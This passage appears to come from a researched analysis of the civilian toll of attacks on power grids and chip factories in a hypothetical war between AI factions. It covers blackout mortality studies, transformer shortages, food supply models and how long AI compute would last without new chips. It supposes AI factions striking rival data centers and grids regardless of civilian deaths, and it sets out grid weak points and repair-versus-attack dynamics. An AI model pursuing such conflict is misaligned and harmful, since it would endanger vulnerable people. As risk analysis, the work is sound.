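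The defender's priorities could matter even more. Ukraine rations electricity partly to keep essential facilities running, but a faction might put its own servers first. Suppose a region uses 18 GW, about as much as Ukraine needs in winter, and the faction's data centers use 1 GW of it. If homes had priority, losing 1 GW of supply could be enough to stop the servers. If the servers had priority and operators could send power anywhere, an attacker would have to destroy more than 17 GW of supply to affect them, and by then homes, hospitals and waterworks would have no power. A real grid is less flexible, so the servers would probably stop sooner, but many people would still lose power first.

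A campaign to shut down machines might also last longer. NATO stopped bombing when Milošević accepted its terms, but a faction that wanted its rival's computers off permanently would have a reason to strike again each time engineers restored power, even if everyone living nearby wanted peace.

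## How power cuts kill, from hours to months

A blackout meant to outlast a data center's backup supplies would have to last days, but it would endanger some people on the same grid within hours. The first to die are people who need electricity to breathe, and more people are at risk once heating, water pumps, phone masts and eventually hospital generators stop working.

Doctors and officials identify only a small share of the deaths caused by power cuts. After Spain lost power for about ten hours in April 2025, authorities confirmed seven deaths there, while two research teams estimated about 150 to 170 excess deaths. The best evidence of the total toll therefore comes from statistical estimates, nearly all of them for accidents and storms, because wartime tolls are even harder to establish.

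### The first hours

Ventilators, oxygen machines and nebulizers, which turn liquid medicine into a mist, let people with serious lung disease live at home. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighborhoods the share is nearly 17 percent, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Some machines have batteries, but they may last only a few hours. When the city lost power on August 14, 2003, failed breathing devices led to a marked rise in emergency calls and hospital visits, as Prezant, Clair and colleagues found in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout on the New York City Healthcare Delivery System*.

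Ordinary outages have a similar effect. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (2026) covers Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. On days when a county had an outage of at least eight hours, emergency admissions for breathing problems were 2.5 percent higher than usual. They were 6.7 percent higher when the outage affected at least 5 percent of the county's electricity customers. Many people in those counties still had power, so the increase among those who lost it was probably larger.

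The 2003 blackout hit New York at about 4:10 on a weekday afternoon. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues, 2024) reports about 800 elevator rescues and 350,000 passengers on subway trains. All 11,600 of the city's traffic signals went dark, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*. Frail people had to climb stairs in the heat, ambulances took longer to reach them, and pharmacies closed. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review of earlier research, lists all three among the likely reasons deaths rose.

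### Days without heat, water or phones

Once the phone masts' batteries run out, someone whose oxygen machine has failed may be unable to call for help. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, households went an average of about 41 days without cell phone service, according to a survey described by Harvard University.

A power cut can stop the water supply in a tall building even when the pipes in the street are full. New York buildings with more than six floors need electric pumps to lift the water, as *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* explains. People on the upper floors may then have to carry water up the stairs, which the oldest and most disabled residents cannot do.

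Texas counted 246 deaths from the freeze and blackout of February 2021 and attributed 161 of them to hypothermia, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Of those 161 people, 125 were at least 60. Older bodies produce less heat, and an older person may not notice how cold a room has become. Another 25 people died because the disaster made an existing illness worse, for example by interrupting dialysis or oxygen treatment.

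Attempts to replace the missing electricity also kill people. Generators and charcoal grills give off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell that builds up quickly indoors. It killed 19 people in Texas, and fires killed 10. Carbon monoxide and fire also caused four of the eight deaths that officials reported from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*). The victims can include healthy young adults and children, who would otherwise be at little risk in a short outage.

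### Weeks without dialysis, refrigeration or hospital fuel

Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most patients need about three sessions a week, and each session uses electricity and more than 100 liters of purified water. Insulin, which many people with diabetes inject, keeps for only about four weeks without refrigeration, or less in hot weather. After Hurricane Maria, people in Puerto Rico struggled to refrigerate medicines and run medical equipment, and fuel shortages made both harder, according to *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*.

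Hospital generators need regular fuel deliveries and eventually break down. A month after Hurricane Maria, only 9 of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* (Rivera-Hernandez, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Dialysis centers were short of generator fuel, clean water and working telephones. The hurricane also interrupted water and sanitation for about half the island's residents. When people cannot wash or flush toilets, infections spread more easily, as they did in Iraq in 1991.

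*Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared death certificates from the six months after the storm with those from the same months a year earlier. The death rate rose by 43 percent for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 23 percent for Alzheimer's disease, 18 percent for cardiovascular disease and 15 percent for diabetes. Cancer deaths did not rise, perhaps because delays in cancer treatment usually take longer to kill. Flooding, mold and blocked roads may also have contributed to the increases.

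Rivera-Hernandez and colleagues followed everyone who received dialysis in Puerto Rico between 2012 and early 2020 and found no rise in their death rate after the hurricane. Officials had made these patients a priority, and the share who had at least one session off the island in the following three months rose from about 7 percent to 13 percent. Cowan and colleagues counted more deaths from end-stage kidney disease, 556 compared with 490, but their count came from death certificates and may include people who were not on dialysis.

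Planners knew who these patients were and could send some of them to places with electricity. They could do much less for a person with a weak heart living alone on the tenth floor, because that person would not be on any list.

### How many people died

The table compares five outages for which researchers have estimated the increase in deaths. A 95 percent interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

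| Outage | Typical length | Estimated excess deaths (95% interval) | Increase over expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025 | About 10 hours | 147 (−35 to 330) or 167 (28 to 300), over three days | 4 to 5% |
| New York City, August 2003 | About a day | About 90 | 25% for non-accidental deaths |
| Tokyo area, September 2019 | From 12 hours to several days | No total published | 11% over three days |
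| Texas, February 2021 | Hours to several days | 702 (426 to 978), in one week | Roughly 17% |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 84 days on average | 2,975 over about six months, or 4,645 (793 to 8,498) over three | Roughly 22%, or 62% |

The percentages rise with the length of the outage, except in New York. But severe weather caused the three longest outages, so the table alone cannot separate the effects of losing power from those of the weather.

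### Ten hours in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, in mild weather and without a storm, which makes its effect on deaths unusually easy to separate from the weather's. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses Spain's daily death monitoring system, which predicted 3,483 deaths over the three days starting on April 28. In fact, 3,630 people died, which is 147 (4.2 percent) more than predicted, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

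That is weak evidence of harm. Deaths were slightly below normal on the day of the blackout, then 84 and 83 above the predicted number on the next two days. García-García and colleagues compared the excess over these three days with three-day excesses in the same weeks of five other years. Eleven of the 162 periods had a larger excess, and several comparable increases came in years without a blackout.

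Konstantinoudis and Riou used daily deaths by region from 2010 onward and compared how well three statistical models predicted ordinary weeks. They also adjusted for temperature, public holidays and the pandemic. Using the best model, they estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain, with an interval of 28 to 300. They describe this as a 2.4 percent increase, but 167 is about 4.8 percent of the roughly 3,480 deaths expected.

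The later estimate is more convincing because its interval excludes zero and the model had performed well on other weeks. But both teams studied essentially the same deaths, so their results don't independently confirm each other. They disagree about who was most at risk. García-García and colleagues found the largest increase among people aged 65 to 84, but Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over, many of whom may have depended on home nursing or care homes.

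Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal, where they estimated 6 excess deaths over three days, with an interval from −65 to 73. This estimate does not rule out a proportional rise as large as Spain's. About 300 people die in Portugal on an ordinary spring day, so such a rise would have meant about 43 extra deaths over the three days, well inside that interval.

Over the full week, the estimate for Spain fell to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, which epidemiologists call mortality displacement. The four extra days also add random variation, so the weekly figure cannot show how much life the victims lost.

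### New York and the Tokyo area

Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* estimated the effect of the 2003 blackout on mortality in New York from 19 years of daily death records, allowing for weather, season and day of the week. Non-accidental deaths rose by 25 percent (interval 12 to 41 percent) and accidental deaths more than doubled, for about 90 excess deaths in total. Mortality stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so deaths brought forward by a few days cannot explain the increase.

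New York's increase was about five times Spain's in percentage terms. The temperature was in the 90s Fahrenheit when New York's power failed, parts of the city had no power until the following evening, and many residents live in tall buildings. But the figure comes from two days in one city and may be unusually high. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study of smaller New York outages between 2002 and 2014, which found increases of 2 to 6 percent over the next one to three days.

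The Tokyo-area study by Yamasaki and colleagues compared districts that lost power after a typhoon on September 9, 2019, with districts that kept it. The typhoon caused outages in 46 of the 136 districts around Tokyo. The study excluded the city itself because ambulance data were unavailable there. It found that ambulance trips for heat illness doubled in the affected districts over the first three days. Deaths from all causes rose by 11 percent, with an uncertainty interval of 2 to 22 percent.

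The evidence that heat illness increased is much stronger than the evidence that deaths did. Yamasaki and colleagues caution that mortality in the affected districts may already have been rising before the typhoon. They also found that heat sent more people to the hospital in districts where electricity use had dropped further, but it did not clearly kill more people there. Ambulances may have reached most patients in time, but they might not in a longer outage with no phones and little fuel.

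Official investigators in Chiba, the worst-hit prefecture, registered nine disaster-related deaths and linked at least seven of them to the loss of power. One of the dead had been unable to use an electric oxygen device at home. Few people there died of injuries or drowning.

### Separating the outage from the storm

The Texas deaths are harder to attribute to the blackout because the cold that caused it could also have killed people in heated homes. The state's count of 246 deaths includes 22 on hazardous roads, which could have happened with the power on. The count leaves out any death that a medical examiner or coroner did not connect to the freeze.

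BuzzFeed News (2021) used deaths from 2015 to 2019 to predict how many Texans would have died in the week ending February 20, 2021, and subtracted deaths from COVID-19. It estimated 702 excess deaths, with an interval of 426 to 978. That is roughly 17 percent of the approximately 4,000 deaths Texas normally has in a week. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who advises the World Health Organization on mortality, later put the figure at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022).

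Neighboring states also had bad weather but mostly kept their power, and their deaths did not spike. Karlinsky concludes that the outage caused most of the excess deaths in Texas. The comparison between states is the best available evidence on the question, though temperatures and housing also differed. State officials reply that the excess is a statistical exercise, while their own figure is a count of deaths. Both figures can be right, because death certificates can omit an outage's role in a death, as may have happened in Kyiv.

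Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because many homes went through the same storm and only some lost power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha and colleagues, 2021) compares Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within a week than residents of other homes, and about 10 percent more likely within 30 days. The storm itself could explain part of the gap, because the homes that lost power may have been where the wind was strongest.

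Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, did the same for 1,174 homes in Texas. They looked at deaths two to five weeks after the storm to capture delayed effects. In homes that had lost power or water, weekly mortality was 0.13 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in other homes. About 0.5 percent of residents die in a normal week, so that is a rise of about a quarter.

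The rise was 0.6 points in homes that had lost both power and water, although the interval runs from 0.04 to 1.16. Homes that had lost only power had no clear increase. An attack that stopped both the grid and the waterworks might therefore be much more dangerous for frail people than one that stopped only the grid.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid, and residents went without power for an average of 84 days, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. The government's first official death toll was 64. Researchers now agree that the true number is higher, but they still disagree about how much higher.

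*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, by Kishore and Marqués, reports a survey of 3,299 randomly chosen households. Interviewers asked about deaths in each household, and the resulting death rate was 62 percent higher than the official rate for the same months of 2016. That implies 4,645 excess deaths between the hurricane and the end of 2017. The interval is very wide, from 793 to 8,498, because a sample of that size would contain only a few dozen deaths. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, since nobody was left to answer. In a Q&A from the Harvard FXB Center (2018), the survey team stresses the range and says it does not know exactly how many people died.

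Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, used registered deaths instead and estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about six months. Puerto Rico had averaged about 84 deaths a day in the same season a year earlier, so this was an increase of roughly 22 percent.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people had left, as it would in Ukraine. A summary on the research archive HydroShare gives about 1,200 deaths using ordinary census estimates of the population, but about 3,000 after allowing for people who fled. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues preferred the higher figure. In the records that Cowan and colleagues examined, there were 1,650 more deaths than in the previous year, without adjusting for migration.

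Some of those who left Puerto Rico may have died elsewhere. From October 2017 to March 2018, mortality among people of Puerto Rican origin on the US mainland was 3.7 percent higher than in earlier years, according to the University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria*. That amounts to 514 additional deaths, which the island's records would not include.

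None of these studies can show how many people would have lived if the hurricane had not damaged the grid. In the household survey, delayed or interrupted medical care accounted for a third of the deaths after the storm, but washed-out roads can delay care just as failed generators can. The George Washington University team that estimated 2,975 deaths said that researchers still needed to find out how the hurricane had contributed to them, according to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months*.

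### From a percentage to a number of deaths

These studies allow a rough calculation for a larger outage:

excess deaths = expected deaths × proportional increase.

About 8,400 people die in the United States on an average day, so a third of the population would normally have about 84,000 deaths in 30 days (8,400 ÷ 3 × 30). If that third lost power for those 30 days, a 4 percent increase in deaths, close to the Spanish estimates, would add about 3,400. The 25 percent increase seen in New York would add about 21,000.

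Both percentages come from blackouts of about a day or less, and nobody has observed either rate holding steady for a month, so this calculation is not a forecast. A 4 percent increase that lasted only three days, as the one in Spain may have, would mean about 340 excess deaths. An increase of 4 percent for ten days and 25 percent for the next twenty, as hospitals ran out of fuel and patients ran out of medicine, would mean about 15,000.

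Puerto Rico is a better guide to a long outage. Its two estimates, 22 and 62 percent, would give about 18,500 and 52,000 deaths. But both include deaths from the hurricane's other damage, and crews and equipment had to reach the island by sea or air. Repairs on the mainland might go faster after an accident, but in a war they could fall further behind each week, particularly if attacks continued.

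People also adapt by moving in with relatives, checking on neighbors and opening heated shelters, which would lower the death toll. But some run generators indoors and die of carbon monoxide poisoning. Leaving helps only if people can go somewhere with power, as Puerto Rico's dialysis patients could. If AI factions attacked each other's data centers in several regions, they could black out the places where evacuees would otherwise find treatment.

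The season could matter as much as the number of people affected. Spain's ten-hour blackout came in mild spring weather, when people could sleep safely in unheated apartments. A blackout of the same length during a Texas freeze would have been more dangerous, and one lasting a week would make many homes too cold for an older person to survive in.

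## Outages lasting many months

Most blackouts end within days because the equipment survives. An outage can last for months if destroyed equipment cannot be replaced quickly, or if the crews and factories needed to replace it have no power either.

### Restarting an undamaged grid

The blackout of August 2003 cut power to much of the northeastern United States, but the grid's protective switches worked and no equipment was damaged. Power was back within two days, according to testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

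Engineers call restarting a grid that has no power a black start. The few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, use batteries or a diesel generator. They then send power to the pumps and fans of bigger stations. Operators usually build several separate islands of stations and customers at once. Before joining two islands, they match the voltage and frequency and wait until the alternating currents rise and fall in step.

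Operators have to reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the running power stations to absorb. Suppose 300 megawatts of generation is running and operators add at most 5 percent of that, or 15 megawatts, at a time. Fifteen megawatts would normally supply about 12,000 American homes. But after a long outage, heaters and refrigerators all switch on together, and if homes draw twice their usual power, operators can connect only 6,000 at a time. They can connect larger blocks as more stations start.

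### Waiting for a transformer

Large power transformers are the main reason an outage might last a year or more. Crews can often mend a power line in days with wire and poles the utility keeps in stock, but manufacturers make only about 1.3 transformers of each design, according to ARPA-E (2026), the US government's energy research agency, and the largest weigh around 400 tons. Moving one can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Electricity Grid* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid* explains that installation then takes skilled crews and weeks of testing.

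American buyers wait two and a half years on average for a power transformer, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). That is about the same as in mid-2025, when Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average at 128 weeks. Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada’s Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) gives two to four years for Canada. In 2020 the wait was only months, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure.

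The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, and only one American mill makes the special steel for their cores. A Johns Hopkins University study forecasts a transformer shortage of almost 15 percent over the next four years if demand stays high, or about 25 percent if a trade disruption also cuts off materials (described in Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment. The growth of AI is therefore probably lengthening the wait for equipment needed to repair a damaged grid.

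Much of the wait for a large transformer is time spent in a queue, since manufacturers could deliver in months six years ago. After a disaster, a government could put damaged utilities first in line. If a country's suppliers can deliver 200 large transformers a year and every other customer waits, replacing 20 would take about five weeks, but replacing 400 would take two years.

Operators can often restore some power before a new transformer arrives. They can reroute electricity, and they may be able to borrow a transformer from a less important substation or bring in a mobile substation on a trailer. These measures might leave a region with rationed power instead of none, but operators run out of these options as the damage spreads.

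### Spare-equipment programs

American utilities share spare equipment through several voluntary programs. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program must share their spare transformers if the president declares an emergency after an act of terrorism. GAO counted 57 members in March 2023. Another program, Grid Assurance, had 31 subscribing companies. It keeps equipment in secure warehouses and plans its transport in advance.

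Most members are large utilities. Some smaller utilities told GAO they could not afford a spare, which can cost up to $10 million. In *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America’s Power Grid*, Giamo (2026) proposes a national reserve, financed by a government loan, that small utilities could also join. But a reserve would need to stock many different designs, and buying them during a shortage could make other buyers wait longer.

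In 2023 GAO recommended that the Energy Department draw up plans to ease the shortage and to help more utilities share equipment. By May 2026 the department had finished neither plan, although it was working on common designs that would make spares easier to swap. In October it offered over $230 million to expand domestic manufacturing (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid*, 2026), but new factories will take years to ease the shortage.

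### Repairs that depend on other repairs

A crew installing a transformer needs diesel for its trucks and crane. The fuel depot needs electricity to pump the diesel, and the company that runs it needs a way to take orders and payment. A transformer factory needs steel from a mill that uses a lot of electricity. In a long outage, grid operators might therefore have to reconnect a depot or a mill before homes. The table shows roughly how other services would fare.

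| Service | What it needs | Stocks | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Power for pumps, treatment chemicals | Hours to days in tanks | Hand-pumped wells, tanker trucks, boiled river water |
| Food | Fuel, refrigeration, payments | Days in shops, longer in warehouses and grain stores | Rationing, shared kitchens, animal feed |
| Fuel | Power for refineries, pipelines and filling stations | Days to weeks in tanks | Rationing, generators at depots |
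| Payments | Power and communications | Cash already in circulation | Credit, barter, foreign currency |

Water runs short first, and the dirty water people use instead spreads disease, as it did in Iraq. Food lasts longer but depends on deliveries by truck. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on threats to the grid, told Congress that a typical city has about three days' supply of food. In 2008 an ice storm in southern China caused widespread power failures that disrupted water supplies and railways, and food ran short in 11 provinces, according to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024).

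People can improvise some services for months, though credit is much easier to improvise than clean water for a million people. When a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for half of 1970, people kept paying with checks that no bank could process, and shopkeepers and pub owners accepted them from customers they knew. This would be harder in a large city, where shopkeepers know fewer of their customers, and Ireland still had electricity.

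*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how spare equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency workers can stop a failure in one system from spreading to others that depend on it, and argues that a catastrophe requires those barriers to fail too. For example, a utility with its own fuel tanks and radios can keep working after the local filling station and phone network have stopped.

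### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

The most alarming estimate for a long outage comes from the debate over electromagnetic pulse, or EMP. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces this burst of energy, which can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. Congress set up Graham's commission in 2001 to study the threat.

At a hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. Bartlett asked whether that was realistic, and Graham replied that it was "in the correct range." Graham thought the remaining 10 percent, or 30 million people, was probably about as many as the country could support as a "basically rural economy."

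Others then repeated the number without its origin. Pry (2014), who had worked with the commission, told Congress that an EMP attack could kill nine in ten Americans. According to Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey attributed estimates of two-thirds and 90 percent to the commission's 2008 report. But the Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* (2017) traced the 90 percent figure to Graham's exchange with Bartlett about the novel. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quoted a looser estimate from another commissioner, Lowell Wood, of tens of millions of deaths or "perhaps a great deal more."

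Graham compares the modern population with that of an earlier rural economy. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. By 1880 it had 50 million people and very little electricity, and it exported grain. The comparison also depends on almost no power returning for a year and little help arriving from abroad. But Americans in 1860 had draft animals, hand tools and farming skills that most people now lack, so the old population figures are not a safe minimum for how many could be fed today.

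Most critics have disputed a different part of the claim, that an EMP could black out the whole country. AlterNet's *The Next Fake Threat* (2005) reports that the physicist Richard Garwin and the former Pentagon testing chief Philip Coyle doubted that a small nuclear weapon could produce such a strong pulse. It also notes that a far more powerful American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out only about 1 percent of the streetlights on Oahu. Graham replies that society now depends much more on electronics, which are easier to damage.

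These objections concern how likely a national blackout is, not how many people would die in one. AI factions might cause such a blackout without nuclear weapons, so the death estimate needs its own evidence.

### Food without electricity or industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, has produced much of the relevant research. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that links the grid to fuel, transport, the internet and the workforce. In its simulation of a cyberattack that cuts power across the United States for weeks or months, people eat much less, but enough calories remain for everyone if people share food fairly. A year-long outage over most of the country could cause famine.

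The results support part of the commission's warning but not the 90 percent figure. Blouin and colleagues tested their model against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019, the longest of which cut power to most of the country for about a week. The blackouts are a useful test of the model's predictions for the early stages of a food crisis, but a weak test of its predictions for what happens after ten months.

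*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, estimates how much farms could grow if the whole world lost its industry. The researchers compared yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat in places that use different amounts of fertilizer, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, then predicted yields without industry. The predicted yields were 15 to 37 percent lower in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks of these inputs, and 35 to 48 percent lower once the stocks ran out. Some regions, including parts of North America, could lose up to 75 percent. The researchers think they probably underestimated the losses because they had no data on improved seed varieties.

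Even a 75 percent loss in crop yields would not by itself starve the United States. American farmers grow about 380 million metric tons of corn a year, mostly for animal feed, fuel and export. At roughly 3,650 calories a kilogram, that is enough energy for 1.8 billion people, so a quarter of it could supply 450 million, more than the country's population. But people would have to plant the same area, harvest it without normal fuel supplies and move the corn from the Midwest to the coasts. Without enough transport, there could be famine even with grain in storage. Corn alone is also a poor diet.

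Cole et al. (2016) are more hopeful. In *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, they conclude that methods that need no industry could feed the world several times over. They calculated how much food is possible, but organizing its production during a collapse would be harder. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers growing edible microbes on natural gas. Feeding everyone in the United States this way would take about 6 percent of the country's current electricity, but even that much would be hard to maintain without modern supply chains for fuel and spare parts.

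### One region, one country or many

How far these findings apply depends mainly on how much of the world still has power.

| Extent of the outage | Outside help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One region | Crews, fuel and food from elsewhere | Many recorded disasters |
| A whole country | From abroad only | Short national blackouts, long shortages in wartime, and models |
| Many countries, with attacks continuing | Little or none | Models, none of which includes continuing attacks |

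Long outages are best understood when they affect a single region. The main estimates of excess deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria come to about 0.1 percent of the population. Ships and aircraft brought in fuel, food and repair crews throughout the outage, and many people could leave.

No modern country has lost all electricity for months. Iraq in 1991 came closest. Even by Daponte's estimate, ruined infrastructure killed only about 0.6 percent of the population. But Iraq kept some electricity, and its people depended on it less than Americans do now. A complete national outage could be many times worse, and the only guide to how much worse is modeling such as Blouin and colleagues'.

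There is even less evidence about outages that affect many countries at once. Moersdorf and colleagues modeled farming after a worldwide loss of industry, and Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2024), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, studied how such a loss would affect trade between countries. Both studies treat the loss as one sudden shock, and neither includes an enemy who bombs ports and power stations again after people repair them.

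### Repairs under continuing attack

After a single disaster, even slow repairs eventually restore the whole grid. In a war, the outcome depends on whether crews can repair equipment faster than attackers destroy it. If both work at steady rates, the share of equipment in working order settles at

working share = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + attack rate).

If crews fix 30 percent of the broken equipment each month and attackers destroy 10 percent of the working equipment, three-quarters of all the equipment works in the long run. If the spares run out and crews can fix only 5 percent a month, the working share falls to a third, even though the attacks are no heavier. A real grid might fail sooner, since some parts matter far more than others.

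Repair rates tend to fall in a long war as spare transformers run out. Neighboring utilities that would normally lend equipment may keep it in case they are attacked next. Crews may also have to wait for hours after a strike because repair teams can be targets, as they have been in Russia's attacks on Ukraine. A utility might even hold back its last spare until the fighting stops, leaving people without power that it could have restored.

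Pauses in fighting can help by letting crews make repairs. In October 2025, Russia and Ukraine agreed to local ceasefires so that crews could mend power lines to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Both countries had reason to fear a nuclear accident there, but AI factions might not share a similar fear about damage to an ordinary power line.

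## Attacks on chip factories and their suppliers

Destroying a leading-edge chip factory would slow the growth of a rival AI faction's compute but leave its existing servers running. How much people would suffer depends on what the factory made, and some of the cheapest chips are among the hardest to do without.

### Leading-edge and mature-node chips

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a size in nanometers. Processes with smaller numbers are newer and fit more circuitry into the same area. Leading-edge plants, which now use processes labeled about 5 nanometers or less, make processors for AI, phones, personal computers and servers. Mature-node plants use older processes to make the chips that run car brakes, patient monitors, factory machines and the control equipment of power grids and waterworks.

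AI servers contain both advanced processors and mature-node chips, which regulate the power that reaches the processors. The OECD's *The chip landscape* points out that one plant can rarely take over another's work. A plant set up for car chips cannot switch to AI processors, and moving a chip even between similar plants can take months of redesign and testing.

Most leading-edge chip production is not for AI. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers (the silicon discs that carry the circuits) in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Phones, personal computers and network equipment used much of the rest.

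Suppose an attack destroyed half of that capacity. AI companies can usually outbid other buyers, so they might still get their full 11 percent. Everyone else would have to share 39 percent instead of 89, a cut of more than half. The attack would hurt phone buyers badly while barely affecting AI developers. AI's share is likely to grow as newer chips move to the most advanced processes, which would spread the harm more evenly.

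### Installed chips keep working

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so it doubles roughly every nine months. When sales grow at a steady rate, the running total grows at the same rate, so about half of all the AI compute ever sold is less than nine months old. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate. But a separate estimate, that the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, gives almost the same result.

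If leading-edge plants stopped today, AI chips would keep shipping for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the factory finishes the part of an AI chip that does the calculating about 16 weeks before the complete chip ships. If other suppliers kept working and shipments stayed on trend during those weeks, the world's stock of AI compute would grow by about a third.

Then the stock would stop growing. After a year, it would be 1.3 times its size on the day of the attack instead of 2.5 times, or just over half of what its owners had expected. After two years, it would be about a fifth of what they had expected. This would greatly harm a faction that needed next year's chips to win, but not one that could win with the chips it already had.

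### How fast the stock would shrink

Without replacements, the stock of working chips would also shrink as chips failed. Most published failure rates count interruptions to a training run, many of which end with a restart and no permanent loss of a chip.

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7 percent of them to GPU problems. If each of these had destroyed a GPU, the run would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 10 percent a year.

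Meta's later figures are better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a run with about 32,000 GPUs. GPU faults caused about a third of them. With the usual eight GPUs in a server, about 3 percent of GPUs would fail each year, again assuming that each fault was permanent.

Other operators had more trouble. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that had 17 failures over 55 days in 2025. If each failure had ruined a GPU, the cluster would have lost them at a rate of about 22 percent a year, but ten of the 17 were errors for which Nvidia recommends a reset, a reboot or a restart.

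The table applies three rates of permanent loss to a stock that nobody can replenish.

| Share lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% |

The lower rates are probably closer to the truth for the chips themselves. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system from 128 second-hand GPUs of a type Nvidia launched about eight years ago and ran it for a year. They replaced only one GPU, along with five ordinary processors and two network cards. They had tested the GPUs first and rejected weak ones, so an untested batch would have done worse. Even so, other parts of a server may wear out before its AI chips do, and owners could keep some machines running with parts from broken ones.

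Failure rates will rise as chips age. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that GPUs last 5 to 7 years. Since most of the world's AI compute is very new, a war that began now could last several years before aging became the main problem.

Owners could also bring retired chips back into service, but those would add little. At current growth rates, chips more than three years old account for only about 6 percent of AI compute ever sold. In one test, Cao and colleagues ran a large language model on 128 old GPUs, which produced about 4 percent as much text per second as eight B200s. The old GPUs also used far more electricity per word, which would be a serious drawback if the enemy were also attacking the power supply.

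### What chip factories depend on

Damage far from a chip factory could also stop production. The factory needs a continuous supply of electricity, extremely pure water and specialty gases. It also needs lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto the wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type. An AI chip then needs fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit.

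A short power cut can disrupt a chip plant's production for weeks. During the freeze of February 2021, utilities in Austin, Texas, cut power to several chip plants to save electricity for other customers. The cuts lasted days, but Samsung's plant did not return to normal output until the end of March.

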